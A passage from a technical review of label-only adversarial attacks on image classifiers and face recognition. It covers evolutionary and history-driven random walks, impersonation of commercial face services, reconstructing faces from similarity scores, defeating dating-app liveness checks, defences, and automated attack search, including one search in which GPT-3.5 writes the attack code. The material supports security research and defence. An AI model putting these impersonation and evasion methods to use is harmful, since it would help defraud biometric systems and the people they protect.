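| Fixed noise distribution | 26 / 19 | 25 / 9.2 | 42 / 26 |
| With covariance adaptation | 24 / 18 | 23 / 8.5 | 38 / 25 |
| Also a random subset of numbers, equal chances | 20 / 15 | 19 / 7.5 | 30 / 20 |
| Also a random subset, chances proportional to C | 17 / 13 | 16 / 6.4 | 26 / 17 |
| Complete attack, in 45 × 45 × 3 numbers | 3.4 / 2.9 | 3.3 / 1.5 | 5.2 / 3.9 |

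Covariance adaptation lowers the MSE by 4% to 10%. Changing only a random subset of the numbers lowers it by another 12% to 21%, and choosing that subset according to C lowers it by a further 13% to 16%. The smaller search space then reduces the MSE by a factor of four to five.

Only the adaptation and the weighted choice learn from earlier queries. Together they reduce the MSE by about a fifth, and so the distance by about a tenth. Most of the gain comes from the smaller space, which the attacker fixes before the first query. Sampling there works much like using low-frequency noise, since an enlarged small pattern is smooth. Learning may help more in the smaller space, where there are 6,075 variances to learn instead of 37,632, but the published tests don't include that comparison.

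The search space can also be too small. Dong and colleagues tried widths of 15, 30, 45, 60 and 112. The narrower spaces gave faster progress early on, but the 15 × 15 × 3 space left relatively large perturbations at the end.

### The same walk with a different distribution

The evolutionary attack is the walk that Brendel and colleagues described, but with different noise and without the separate query for the sideways step. As published, it also omits the projection back onto the sphere, so μ must be large enough to offset the distance that the noise adds.

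The Boundary Attack adapts two parameters during a run, δ and ε. The evolutionary attack adapts μ and one variance for each coordinate of its search space. The size of that space, the share of coordinates the attack changes and the relative length of the noise stay fixed.

Even the version with a fixed distribution (first row of the table) had an MSE roughly a third to a fifth of the Boundary Attack's after the same number of queries. The simpler step rule may therefore matter more than the learning, perhaps because it needs only one query per step.

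The attack also works on ordinary photographs. In untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50 with 100 ImageNet images, its average MSE after 10,000 queries corresponded to a typical change of 3.4 brightness levels out of 255, compared with 17 for the Boundary Attack. In targeted attacks, the figures were 8.5 and 29. After only 1,000 queries, the changes in untargeted attacks were 21 and 52 levels. The variances had hardly changed from their starting values by then, so something other than learning must explain the early lead.

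### Steering away from failed steps

The evolutionary attack updates its matrix only after a success, so it learns nothing from most of its queries. Shi, Han and Tian (2020), in *Polishing Decision-based Adversarial Noise with a Customized Sampling*, argue that failed queries are also informative, because a failed step points across the boundary. Their Customized Adversarial Boundary attack (CAB) changes both the mean and the variance of the noise.

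CAB's variance rule makes the standard deviation of the noise in each number proportional to the size of the current perturbation there. Multiplying Gaussian noise by Brunner and colleagues' difference mask gives the same distribution. Shi and colleagues derive the rule from the expected reduction in distance, but the derivation doesn't fully justify it, because maximizing that reduction alone would put all the noise into the single number with the largest perturbation. The rule is more plausible as a compromise between shrinking the perturbation and exploring other directions. CAB also restricts each step to the 20% of numbers with the largest perturbations.

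CAB stores every noise vector that has failed since the last success and uses the negative of their average as the mean of the next draw. For example, if three failed vectors have the values 0.6, 0.3 and 0 in one coordinate, their average there is 0.3, so the next draw has mean −0.3 in that coordinate. The attack clears the stored vectors after each success because the current image has changed.

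The gain from this is modest. On a flat boundary where 12% of candidates survive, failed draws lie on average about 0.2 standard deviations from the sampling mean, in the direction away from the adversarial region. Shifting the mean of the next draw by the same amount in the opposite direction raises the survival rate to about 16%. CAB also starts collecting failed draws again after every success.

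The paper's ablation supports this. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of 64×64-pixel photographs, the attack started from adversarial examples produced by a transfer attack, with a median L2 distance of 0.496. With 300 queries, the variance rule alone lowered the median to 0.314. Adding only the failed draws to that rule gave 0.304, and adding only a schedule that shortens the steps by 1% after each success gave 0.293. All three together gave 0.269.

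Against models other than the substitute, CAB ended closer to the original image than the Boundary Attack, the Biased Boundary Attack and the evolutionary attack in every test, though its lead over the evolutionary attack was often small. With an Inception-v3 substitute and a ResNet-18 target, for example, the median distance was 0.263 for CAB, 0.269 for the evolutionary attack and 0.384 for the Boundary Attack. The evolutionary attack could learn little from so few queries, so it remains unclear which way of learning is better over a long run.

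### Learning from both kinds of answer

Li, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Aha! Adaptive History-driven Attack for Decision-based Black-box Models*, object that the evolutionary attack learns only from successful queries and CAB only from failed ones. They also point out that variance does not capture direction. If increasing a pixel's value has kept succeeding, raising the variance makes larger decreases as likely as larger increases. Their attack, AHA, learns the mean of the sampling distribution instead of its variance.

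AHA draws its noise η from a Gaussian with mean m and unit variance. After each query it updates the mean:

m ← 0.99 · m + 0.01 · η after a success,

m ← 0.99 · m − 0.01 · η after a failure.

The justification is that the boundary is nearly flat, so a direction that worked a few steps ago should still be a good one. A flat boundary also makes failures as useful in total as successes, although each failure is less informative and there are more of them. This is because draws with mean zero roughly cancel out over many queries, so the sum of the failed draws is roughly the opposite of the sum of the successful ones.

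In an ablation using targeted attacks on a ResNet-50 with 20,000 queries, AHA ended at a mean L2 distance of 6.95 when it learned only from failures, 7.47 when it learned only from successes, and 6.20 when it learned from both. Li and colleagues didn't report a run without memory of earlier queries, so how much the history helps overall is unknown.

AHA also sets the pull differently from the earlier walks. For each query, it takes the actual reduction in distance and the reduction the step should have produced, and divides the smaller by the larger to get a ratio r. A failed query counts as r = 0. Every 30 queries, the attack multiplies the pull by (r̄ + 0.8)², where r̄ is the average ratio. The pull stays the same at r̄ = 0.2, so if every accepted step had r = 1, this would be a one-fifth rule that reacts more strongly. This method improved on the ordinary one-fifth rule by 7% on the ResNet-50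 and 5% on an Inception-v3. It is sensitive to the constant, and with 0.6 in place of 0.8, the ResNet-50 distance rose to 20.8.

To avoid getting stuck, AHA accepts any candidate that meets the criterion, even one farther from the original. The current image is therefore not always the closest found so far, and an attacker has to store the closest one separately.

As with the evolutionary attack, much of AHA's performance comes from searching a smaller space. AHA draws its noise in one sixteenth of the dimensions and then enlarges it. Without this, the mean distance was 10.82 instead of 6.20 on the ResNet-50, and 22.20 instead of 10.98 on the Inception-v3. Low-frequency DCT noise did about as well as enlargement, but combining the two was worse than using neither.

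The main comparison tested targeted attacks on 100 pairs of ImageNet photographs, with 20,000 queries and no substitute model. The table gives mean L2 distances.

| Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 11.83 | 12.01 | 32.15 |
| Biased Boundary Attack | 15.14 | 13.18 | 20.33 |
| Evolutionary attack | 8.31 | 8.24 | 14.49 |
| SurFree | 6.58 | 8.45 | 14.08 |
| AHA | 6.01 | 6.20 | 10.98 |

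AHA's distance was 9% smaller than SurFree's on VGG-16 and 22% smaller on Inception-v3. Li and colleagues claim a lead of at least 24.3% over the second-best method, but they take that method to be the evolutionary attack, and SurFree did better than it on both of these models. The comparison also leaves out CAB, the closest relative of AHA. AHA's memory takes time to build up, and the Biased Boundary Attack had a higher success rate until AHA overtook it after nearly 10,000 queries.

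AHA did not beat HopSkipJump on every network. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network with 50,000 queries, HopSkipJump reached a smaller mean distance (0.27) than AHA (0.32). On an adversarially trained one, AHA did better, with 1.88 against 2.63 for HopSkipJump.

### Larger populations

The (1+1) strategy tests one candidate before drawing the next, while larger strategies draw a whole population at once and rank its members. Tajima and Ono (2024), in *EvolBA*, combine a larger strategy with the Boundary Attack. For a 224-pixel photograph, EvolBA draws 39 candidates around the current image. It gives more weight to the adversarial candidates that lie closer to the original, reverses the direction of the failed ones, and moves along the weighted sum. A binary search then brings the image back to the boundary. The procedure resembles HopSkipJump, except that the diagonal covariance matrix carries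 over from one round to the next. Tajima and Ono report smaller perturbations than earlier attacks on images that are difficult for those attacks, which doesn't establish that EvolBA's perturbations are smaller on average.

DACES, an attack by Duwe and colleagues, uses a population of 23 and starts at the original image instead of far away from it. It widens its noise in each round until a candidate changes the label, and only then starts to learn the sampling distribution. Duwe and colleagues report the best average perturbations among the attacks they compared on ImageNet and CIFAR-100. DACES is also much faster because it queries the model with a whole population at once, averaging 25 seconds on ImageNet against 300 for the (1+1) attack of Dong and colleagues.

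## Attacks on face verification and identification

Dong and colleagues built their evolutionary attack for face recognition because they believed most deployed face systems return only a final decision. A face system reaches that decision differently from an ImageNet classifier, which affects what counts as a successful attack and what the attacker needs to start.

### From a photograph to a decision

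A face system must handle people who were not in its training data, so it compares pictures instead of picking from a fixed list of labels as an ImageNet classifier does. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026) describe the usual steps in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense*. A detector finds the face, and an alignment step rotates and scales it so the eyes and other landmarks sit in standard positions. A neural network then turns the face into a list of numbers, which the system compares with a stored list.

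The list of numbers is the feature vector, or template, and typically has several hundred entries. Training pulls together the vectors of pictures of the same person and pushes apart those of different people. The usual measure of closeness between two vectors a and b is their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_d b_d) / (‖a‖ · ‖b‖).

With only two numbers per face, the vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) have a similarity of 0.

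In verification, the system compares a new picture with one stored picture and accepts them as the same person if their similarity exceeds a threshold. Face unlock on a phone works this way. In identification, the system compares the new picture with a gallery of known people and returns the closest match.

The threshold is a compromise between accepting strangers and rejecting the rightful user. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RobFR*, picked the threshold that gave the best accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard set of web photographs. For the face model ArcFace, it corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.28. Operators of systems that guard something valuable set stricter thresholds based on the false match rate, the share of pairs of different people that the system wrongly accepts. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking High Confidence*, estimated that four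 openly available models need thresholds between 0.52 and 0.55 to lower that rate to one in a million.

### Dodging and impersonation

Dodging means avoiding recognition, and impersonation means passing as a particular other person. Dong and colleagues express both as adversarial criteria. Let f(x*) be the system's output for the altered picture x*. In verification, the output is 1 for "same person" and 0 for "different people", and in identification it is a person's identity. Let y be the true identity and y* the one the attacker wants.

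| Task | Dodging succeeds if | Impersonation succeeds if |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | f(x*) = 0 | f(x*) = 1 |
| Identification | f(x*) ≠ y | f(x*) = y* |

A verification system computes a similarity to many decimal places but returns only one bit, indicating whether the similarity is above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.28, similarities of 0.05 and 0.27 produce the same answer, so an attacker can't tell when an attempt has almost succeeded. Ten thousand queries yield at most 10,000 bits, fewer than the 37,632 numbers in one of the face pictures.

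Verification has only two possible answers, so an untargeted attack on it is the same as a targeted one. Dodging and impersonation attacks differ in their starting image. For dodging, Dong and colleagues start from random noise, which matches nobody. A deployed system with a face detector would probably reject such an image before comparing it with anything.

To impersonate someone, an attacker needs a picture that the system already accepts as that person. An attacker without one could try strangers' faces, but would need about 1,000 on average at a false match rate of one in a thousand, and about a million at one in a million.

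Dong and colleagues started their impersonation attacks from the picture the system had on file, which a real attacker may not have. In response to reviewers, they repeated the verification test with a different picture of the same person. After 100,000 queries, the average MSE was slightly lower than with the original picture on all three models (1.1 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ on ArcFace, for example). The starting picture therefore matters little in a long attack, though it may matter more in a short one.

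### Tests on three face models

Dong and colleagues attacked SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace, three networks trained to keep a margin between the vectors of different people. For verification on LFW, they used 500 pairs of pictures of the same person for dodging and 500 pairs of different people for impersonation. The models judged all the original pictures correctly. The table gives the average MSE on ArcFace, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

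| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, dodging | 2.4 × 10⁻² | 1.6 × 10⁻² | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Evolutionary attack, dodging | 2.8 × 10⁻³ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Boundary Attack, impersonation | 2.0 × 10⁻² | 9.2 × 10⁻³ | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Evolutionary attack, impersonation | 2.3 × 10⁻³ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

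In dodging attacks with 5,000 queries, the Boundary Attack's MSE is 107 times that of the evolutionary attack. The Boundary Attack typically changes a pixel by 32 brightness levels out of 255, and the evolutionary attack by 3. With 100,000 queries, the ratio falls to 1.4, and both attacks typically change a pixel by about one level, which is too little to see.

The narrowing gap means the evolutionary attack is much faster but does not end up with much closer adversarial examples. Someone testing their own model with 100,000 queries per picture would reach nearly the same conclusion with either attack. An attacker limited to a few thousand queries would get a usable picture from the evolutionary attack and a heavily speckled one from the Boundary Attack. The Boundary Attack catches up by 100,000 queries partly because face pictures are small. On ImageNet photographs, which have four times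 as many pixel values, its untargeted MSE on a ResNet-50 after 100,000 queries was still more than four times that of the evolutionary attack.

The evolutionary attack's changes were small on every pair, not just on average. After 100,000 queries, its largest MSE for any pair on any of the three models was 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, a typical change of 2.7 levels. Tests on MegaFace, another face dataset, gave similar results.

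Dong and colleagues also ran the gradient-based attack PGD against CosFace, using a binary search to find the smallest perturbation with which it succeeded. PGD's average MSE was 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ for dodging and 8.0 × 10⁻⁶ for impersonation, compared with 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ and 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ for the evolutionary attack. Since PGD did worse than an attack that uses only labels, it was probably a weak benchmark here. PGD is designed to find the most damaging change within a fixed limit, and the binary search only partly adapts it to finding the smallest change.

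In these results, impersonation was harder than dodging only in identification, although Yang and colleagues call it generally harder. In verification, impersonation needed a smaller perturbation than dodging on all three models after 100,000 queries. In identification against a gallery of 500 people, it needed a larger one on all three, by a factor of 1.6 to 2.3 in MSE. This is probably because an impersonator in verification only has to pass one threshold, while in identification the altered picture has to match the target better than it matches any of the other 499 people, including the person in the original picture.

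### Changing only the face

The evolutionary attack uses some of its queries on the background, which has little effect on a face model's output. *Geometrically Adaptive Dictionary Attack on Face Recognition* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) confines the perturbation to the face. Its method fits a three-dimensional face model to the picture once, before the attack starts. It then searches for the perturbation on a flat map of the face's surface and projects it onto the face for each query.

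The flat map also lets the attacker apply a perturbation that fooled the system on one picture to the next face, whatever its pose. For dodging, the attack takes the perturbation stored for the most similar face and enlarges it by 5% at a time until the system gives the wrong answer.

Byun and colleagues tested several label-only attacks against a ResNet-50 ArcFace model, using 500 LFW pairs for each task. The table gives average L2 distances. For a picture of this size, a distance of 1 corresponds to a typical change of 1.3 brightness levels.

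| Attack | Dodging, 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 | Impersonation, 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 17.54 | 4.66 | 2.57 | 22.19 | 8.29 | 4.20 |
| HopSkipJump | 11.40 | 3.80 | 2.32 | 18.72 | 6.40 | 3.58 |
| Evolutionary attack | 13.73 | 2.74 | 1.44 | 14.84 | 3.43 | 1.82 |
| Evolutionary attack, face only | 7.99 | 1.81 | 1.20 | 10.85 | 2.63 | 1.57 |
| Face only, with stored perturbations | 6.39 | 1.71 | 1.19 | not used | not used | not used |

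Byun and colleagues found that the plain evolutionary attack made a typical change of 1.9 levels after 10,000 dodging queries, almost exactly the same as Dong and colleagues' result. Byun's group used a slightly larger search space and longer steps, so the agreement is good evidence that the result does not depend on one laboratory's settings.

Confining the search to the face cuts the distance by 42% at 1,000 queries but by only 17% at 10,000. The background made up less than 30% of these closely cropped images on average, so excluding it can explain only part of the early gain. Stored perturbations help for the first few thousand queries but make almost no difference by 10,000. Byun and colleagues did not use them for impersonation, because a perturbation that resembles one person does not help an attacker pass as another.

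Impersonation was easier on a second set of pictures with more varied poses, where the plain evolutionary attack ended at 0.96, compared with 1.82 on the first set. Byun and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best accuracy on each set. Pictures of the same person in different poses match less well, so the best threshold for the second set was probably lower and therefore easier for an impostor to pass.

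A deeper and more accurate network, CurricularFace with a ResNet-100, needed larger perturbations. Yang and colleagues similarly found, using gradient-based and transfer attacks on 15 models, that the size and type of network affected robustness more than the training loss did, although SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace are distinguished by their loss.

### The test on Tencent's service

Dong and colleagues also attacked a commercial service, the face verification interface of Tencent's AI Open Platform. They chose 10 pairs of LFW pictures of different people and altered one picture in each pair until the service matched it with the other, using at most 10,000 queries per pair.

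| Attack | Average MSE | Typical change in brightness levels |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 1.63 × 10⁻² | 33 |
| OPT | 1.71 × 10⁻² | 33 |
| Evolutionary attack | 2.54 × 10⁻³ | 13 |

The label-only attack of Ilyas and colleagues found no adversarial image within the limit. The evolutionary attack clearly did best, but its typical change of 13 levels is still visible. Its MSE on the service was 65 times the 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ it had reached on ArcFace with the same number of queries.

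The service returned a similarity score rather than a label. Dong and colleagues counted a score above 90 as "same person" and anything else as "different people", and their attack used only this result. The test therefore simulates an application, such as a bank's, that calls the service and tells the user only whether the check succeeded. Someone querying the service directly would also have seen the score and could have used a stronger attack.

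The threshold of 90 also affects the result. In *RobFR*, Tencent's service was most accurate on LFW at a threshold of 51.23. If the two tests used the same scale and a similar version of the service, 90 is very strict, and an application with a more typical threshold would have been easier to fool. The strict threshold may account for much of the gap between the service and ArcFace.

Ten pairs are too few for a precise comparison, and Dong and colleagues report no spread for this test. The evolutionary attack's average could come from one pair with an MSE of 2.5 × 10⁻² and nine with an MSE near zero. The ranking of the attacks is probably right, because the large difference between them agrees with the tests on 500 pairs, but the size of the lead is uncertain.

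### Cameras and liveness checks

Dong and colleagues uploaded their altered pictures directly. *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition*, a survey by Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra (2020), distinguishes such digital attacks, which modify a picture after the camera has taken it, from physical attacks, which change the face in front of the camera. A phone or a border gate takes its own picture, so lighting, printing and camera noise would probably destroy a change of one or two brightness levels. A liveness check, which tests whether a real person is present, would also stop many printed photographs.

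An attacker attempting impersonation starts from a photograph of the target that the system already accepts, and could simply upload that photograph. Making thousands of queries to alter it is useful only if a person or another program also checks the picture, for example when an applicant submits a passport photograph that has to look like the applicant.

Physical attacks use changes that a camera can pick up. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) lists stickers, glasses, make-up, 3D-printed masks and projected light patterns. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025), Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues designed a grey forehead patch with about 10,000 queries to an ArcFace model. They report that the patch prevented recognition in physical tests and also fooled FaceNet, which they had not queried. Their attack used similarity scores rather than labels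 alone.

Patches are harder to design with labels alone. In a label-only test on face verification, *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (2023) found that several methods almost always succeeded at dodging but hardly ever at impersonation, and attributed this to the limited information in the label. A random patch can make a face unrecognisable by covering part of it, but it is very unlikely to make the face look like a particular person. The paper's own method starts from a picture of the target, as the random walks do, and did much better.

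A digital attack can sometimes get past a liveness check if the attacker controls the stored picture instead of the live one, because the person in front of the camera is real. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, made synthetic faces that looked like other people but matched the researchers' own faces. The researchers used these faces as profile pictures on three dating apps and then took the apps' live face checks themselves. They received verification badges, although the attack worked only partly on one app.

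### What a similarity score gives away

The two papers by Kim and colleagues at Hanyang University attack Amazon's face comparison service, which returns a confidence score from 0 to 100. They show how much Dong and colleagues gave up by ignoring Tencent's score.

The attacker prepares 100 faces and asks the service to compare each one with the target's picture. After converting the confidence scores to cosine similarities, the attacker has one equation for each face:

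x_i · y ≈ s_i.

Here x_i is the vector that the attacker's own model gives the i-th face, y is the unknown vector of the target, and s_i is the similarity. Solving the 100 equations gives an estimate of y, and a second network turns the estimate into a picture of a face. The picture may not look like the target to a person, but the service matches the two. This works because different face models arrange people in similar ways.

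If the vectors have d = 512 numbers, a common size, 100 equations cannot determine all of y. For faces in random directions, the part of y that the equations determine has an average cosine similarity with y of about √(100/512) = 0.44. That would pass a threshold of 0.34, which the 2025 paper gives as typical of the strictest settings in many face models, but not the thresholds above 0.5 that correspond to a false match rate of one in a million. The 2026 attack therefore uses faces that lie along the directions in which people's vectors vary most. The average similarity in its test rises to 0.64 with perfect reconstruction.

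At Amazon's default threshold of 80, the 2025 attack succeeded on up to 93.9% of targets in its main test. At 99, which Amazon recommends for law enforcement, it succeeded on up to 13.7%. On CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits, its best results were 99.2% at 80 and 41.0% at 99. The 2026 attack succeeded on 92.8% of LFW targets at 99. Both attacks use 100 queries per target, not counting a one-off preparation in which the attacker compares the 100 faces with each other. This adds nearly 5,000 comparisons, but the attacker can reuse the results for every target.

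If the system returned only a yes or no, the same 100 queries would reveal almost nothing, because practically every answer would be "different people" and the attack would have no scores to use in its equations. *Breaking High Confidence* calls hiding the score the obvious defence, but notes that insiders with access to the raw results could still carry out the attack. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* warns that returning only the decision might conflict with European rules on the right to an explanation. That is debatable, since an explanation need not include a precise score.

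Other recent tests of commercial services also report scores. *Adv-CPG* (2025), which generates altered portraits to protect people's privacy, reports average confidence scores of about 77.5 from Face++ and 63.0 from Aliyun, two Chinese services. *Flux-Guard* (2026) used the same two services and the same measure. An average score does not show how many pictures would have passed a given threshold, so these results are hard to compare with the success rates on Amazon's service.

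### Defences for face systems

Yang and colleagues tested nine defended models and found adversarial training the most robust, though it lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures and required a lot of computation. *Face-Off* (2020) also measured a loss of accuracy. *Perturbation Inactivation Based Adversarial Defense for Face Recognition* (2022), however, reports only a negligible improvement from adversarial training on a set of altered LFW pictures. The tests used different attacks and models, so the benefit of adversarial training for faces seems to depend on the setting.

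The 2022 paper proposes removing the perturbation before the picture reaches the recognition model, which an operator can do without retraining anything. The altered pictures had fooled services from Amazon, Microsoft, Baidu and Face++, and cleaning them improved the results of all four. But the pictures came from a transfer attack that did not account for the cleaning step. An attacker who queries the defended system sees the effect of the cleaning in every answer, and a random walk would keep only the changes that survive it. The test therefore does not show how well the defence would work against a label-only attack.

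A strict false match rate and a hidden score have few drawbacks for the operator and prevent the fastest attacks. Kim and colleagues also tried changing the model. In the 2026 tests, an attack that reads scores and relies on a substitute model succeeded 41.3% of the time against a network that spreads people's vectors more evenly, compared with 89.3% and 84.9% against two comparable networks. It succeeded 0.13% of the time against a network designed to arrange the vectors differently from openly available models. The evolutionary attack uses no substitute, so an unusual arrangement would not necessarily slow it down.

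## Searching for better random walks by computer

The random walks described so far differ mainly in how they draw the next candidate, and in each case a person chose the rule. Fu, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *AutoDA*, automated that choice. Their program generated billions of short formulas at random, discarded those that could not work, and tested the rest on a small classifier. They wanted to find better attacks and to learn whether the hand-made rules were sensible. The group, based mainly at Tsinghua University, had released an earlier version as *Automated Decision-based Adversarial Attacks* (2021).

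### A template with one missing function

Fu and colleagues noticed that programs for the Boundary Attack and the evolutionary attack differ mainly in a short piece of code, without loops, that turns the current image into a candidate. They fixed everything else as a template, including the test for keeping a candidate and the step-size rule. The computer searches only for this piece of code, a function named generate().

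The function receives the current image x, the original x₀, newly drawn Gaussian noise n, and the step size s. It can use ten operations: adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing two numbers; adding and subtracting two images; multiplying and dividing an image by a number; and computing a dot product or a length. The Boundary Attack's own step is a sequence of 20 such operations, so the search could find it.

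These operations restrict the search more than their number suggests. An image can only be added to another image or scaled by a number, so the output of every program has the form

x_new = a · x + b · x₀ + c · n.

The program determines only how the three numbers a, b and c depend on s and on the lengths and dot products of the inputs. It can't smooth the noise, concentrate it where the images differ, or store earlier queries. Smooth noise and smaller search spaces, which it can't use, gave the hand-made walks some of their largest gains.

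The form also limits the possible improvement. Apart from making the whole image lighter or darker, each candidate lies in the plane through the original, the current image and one random direction. On a flat boundary, a walk that moves in such planes can be at most about six times as fast as the Boundary Attack's walk with ideal step sizes, and a program that doesn't know the boundary's slope gains less.

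### From 125 billion programs to two

Nearly all purely random programs are useless, so Fu and colleagues changed the generator in two ways. Every program starts with three quantities already computed: the difference between the original and the current image, the length of that difference, and its direction. The generator also favours programs that use the results of their own earlier lines, because a random program otherwise computes many things that never affect its output.

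Each program then had to pass two checks, neither of which needs a classifier:

1. The output must depend on all three of x, x₀ and n. A program that only blends the current image with the original uses no noise, so it fails.
2. The candidate must be closer to the original than the current image is. A program that only adds noise to the current image fails this one.

The search put about 125 billion programs through two checks. The first removed 45.475% and the second 54.497% of the original total, which left 0.028%, or about 35 million.

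Fu and colleagues scored the survivors by running them as attacks on a small EfficientNet, an image network designed to need little computation. The network separated only two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, aeroplanes and cars, and processed more than 60,000 images a second on one graphics card. A program's score was its final distance from the original image divided by its starting distance, so that a lucky starting image would not improve the score. Each program first ran for 100 steps on a handful of images, and only the best in each batch then ran for 10,000 steps.

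The search consisted of 50 separate runs of 500 million queries each, or about 700 queries per surviving program. According to the *Artifact Appendix* that accompanies the code, each run took about two hours on a GTX 1080 Ti, a card from 2017. At the same rate, scoring all 125 billion programs would have taken about 40 years.

The best program in each run ended, on average, at 1.797% of its starting distance, with a standard deviation of 0.043 percentage points across the 50 runs. Running the search again therefore gives almost the same best score, though almost certainly from a different program. This suggests that more runs of the same size would improve the score very little, but it doesn't rule out a much better program that turns up less than once in 100 billion draws.

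### How the discovered attacks compare

The two best programs have 10 and 13 statements, compared with 20 for the Boundary Attack. Fu and colleagues ran both as untargeted attacks with up to 20,000 queries on eight larger networks. These were four ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, and two ImageNet networks.

On the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, both programs were much stronger than the Boundary Attack. They also got closer to the original image than the other attacks did for roughly the first 7,000 queries, but Sign-OPT ended with slightly smaller perturbations. The scoring method may have contributed to this pattern, because a program that starts slowly and finishes well would have been eliminated after the first 100 steps, before the longer run.

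The 2021 version claimed "comparable or better" performance relative to the best existing attacks. The published version, which also included HopSkipJump in its tests, claims only comparable performance on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This is still notable for a formula of 10 or 13 lines that the search had tested only on images of aeroplanes and cars.

Both programs share the Boundary Attack's main ingredients: random noise, a pull towards the original, and a step size that depends on recent success. The search did not rediscover these independently, because the first check requires noise, the second requires a pull, and the template supplies the step-size rule. It did show that the details can be simpler, since the discovered programs use one step size and one query per step, while the Boundary Attack uses two of each.

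Fu and colleagues conclude that the expert-designed attacks are "near optimal in our search space", which is broader than their evidence supports. HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT, the attacks that the programs roughly matched, are outside the search space because they combine the answers to many queries before they move. The evolutionary attack is also outside it because it carries its learned variances from one step to the next. The Boundary Attack is in the search space, but shorter programs clearly beat it. So the search supports the basic idea of the random walk but not the formula that Brendel and colleagues chose. It also suggests that a walk without memory or smooth noise can't do much better than these programs.

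### A language model as the programmer

Fu and colleagues wrote about 4,000 lines of C++ and 2,000 lines of Python to generate, check and score their programs. In *L-AutoDA*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) replaced the random generator with a language model, GPT-3.5, which writes generate() directly as Python code. They estimate that this shortens the work from one or two months to one or two days, but don't say how they got either figure.

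The prompt describes the inputs, lists much the same operations as AutoDA, and asks for a novel algorithm. The language model then takes over the roles of mutation and selection's partner, crossover, in an evolutionary loop:

1. The model writes an initial set of 10 functions.
2. A test script runs each function as an attack on the first eight CIFAR-10 test images, with at most 8,000 queries per image. The function's score is the mean L2 distance at the end.
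3. The model receives pairs of functions and combines each pair into a new one. Half the time, it is also asked to make a small change.
4. The best functions survive, and the loop repeats for 20 generations.

This amounts to roughly 200 functions and 13 million queries, about 2,000 times fewer than AutoDA used. A language model rarely writes a formula that ignores the noise or moves the image to a random place, so the search needs far fewer attempts.

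Guo and colleagues took the rest of the attack from AutoDA, including the step-size rule. After each query, the rule updates a running success rate p to 0.95p, plus 0.05 if the query succeeded. The step size s shrinks by up to 6.7% per query when p is below 25% and grows by up to 4.1% when p is above 25%. The 25% target is close to that of the one-fifth rule in the evolutionary attack.

The evolved functions overtook both the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump in the sixth generation according to the paper's text, but in the thirteenth according to a caption. The best function of the last generation was then compared with both attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and an undefended ResNet-18. An attack succeeded if it ended within an L2 distance of 0.5 of the original image.

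| Attack | Mean distance, 2,500 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 | Success, 2,500 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 1.91 | 1.09 | 0.45 | 14.7% | 26.2% | 65.5% |
| HopSkipJump | 2.05 | 1.28 | 0.90 | 9.2% | 16.1% | 24.6% |
| L-AutoDA | 1.52 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 80.3% |

L-AutoDA has the smallest mean distance in every column, but at 5,000 queries it succeeds on almost no images, while the Boundary Attack succeeds on a quarter of them. This discrepancy is due to the evolved function.

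### What the evolved function does

With x as the current image and d = x₀ − x, the function is

x_new = x + s · (d + d/m) + s · (n + s · n/m),

where m is the length of d or of n, whichever is larger. Guo and colleagues describe the terms with m as additional search vectors. They have almost no effect. The noise for a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers and a length of about 55, which is longer than practically any distance between two images with pixel values from 0 to 1. Dividing by m therefore makes the extra pull 1.8% of the main one. Since s starts at 0.001, the extra noise is about 0.002% of the main noise. What remains is

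x_new ≈ x + s · (x₀ − x) + s · n.

This is about the simplest random walk possible. It moves a fraction s of the way to the original and adds noise with standard deviation s.

Unlike the Boundary Attack's sideways step, the noise doesn't shrink with the distance unless s does. The attack typically gets closer only if s stays below about 2d²/3,072, where d is now the distance, because otherwise the noise adds more distance than the pull removes. This limit depends on the distance but not on how near the decision boundary is, so all the images approach their originals at about the same pace. After 5,000 queries, the mean distance was 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.14, so most images were still just outside the success limit of 0.5. By then the Boundary Attack had already succeeded on the easy images but was far behind on the hard ones.

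The missing scaling may also make the function fragile. Suppose the current image is on a flat boundary whose shortest distance from the original is r. The pull moves the image s · r towards the wrong side, and the noise moves it s · g, where g is a standard normal draw. The candidate survives only if g is at least about r, whatever s is. If r = 0.3, which is plausible for an undefended CIFAR-10 network, 38% of candidates survive, but if r = 2, as for a network that resists small changes, only 2% do. Smaller steps restore the Boundary Attack's success rate but wouldn't restore this function's, so the walk would probably stall against many adversarially trained networks. Guo and colleagues tested the function only on an undefended network.

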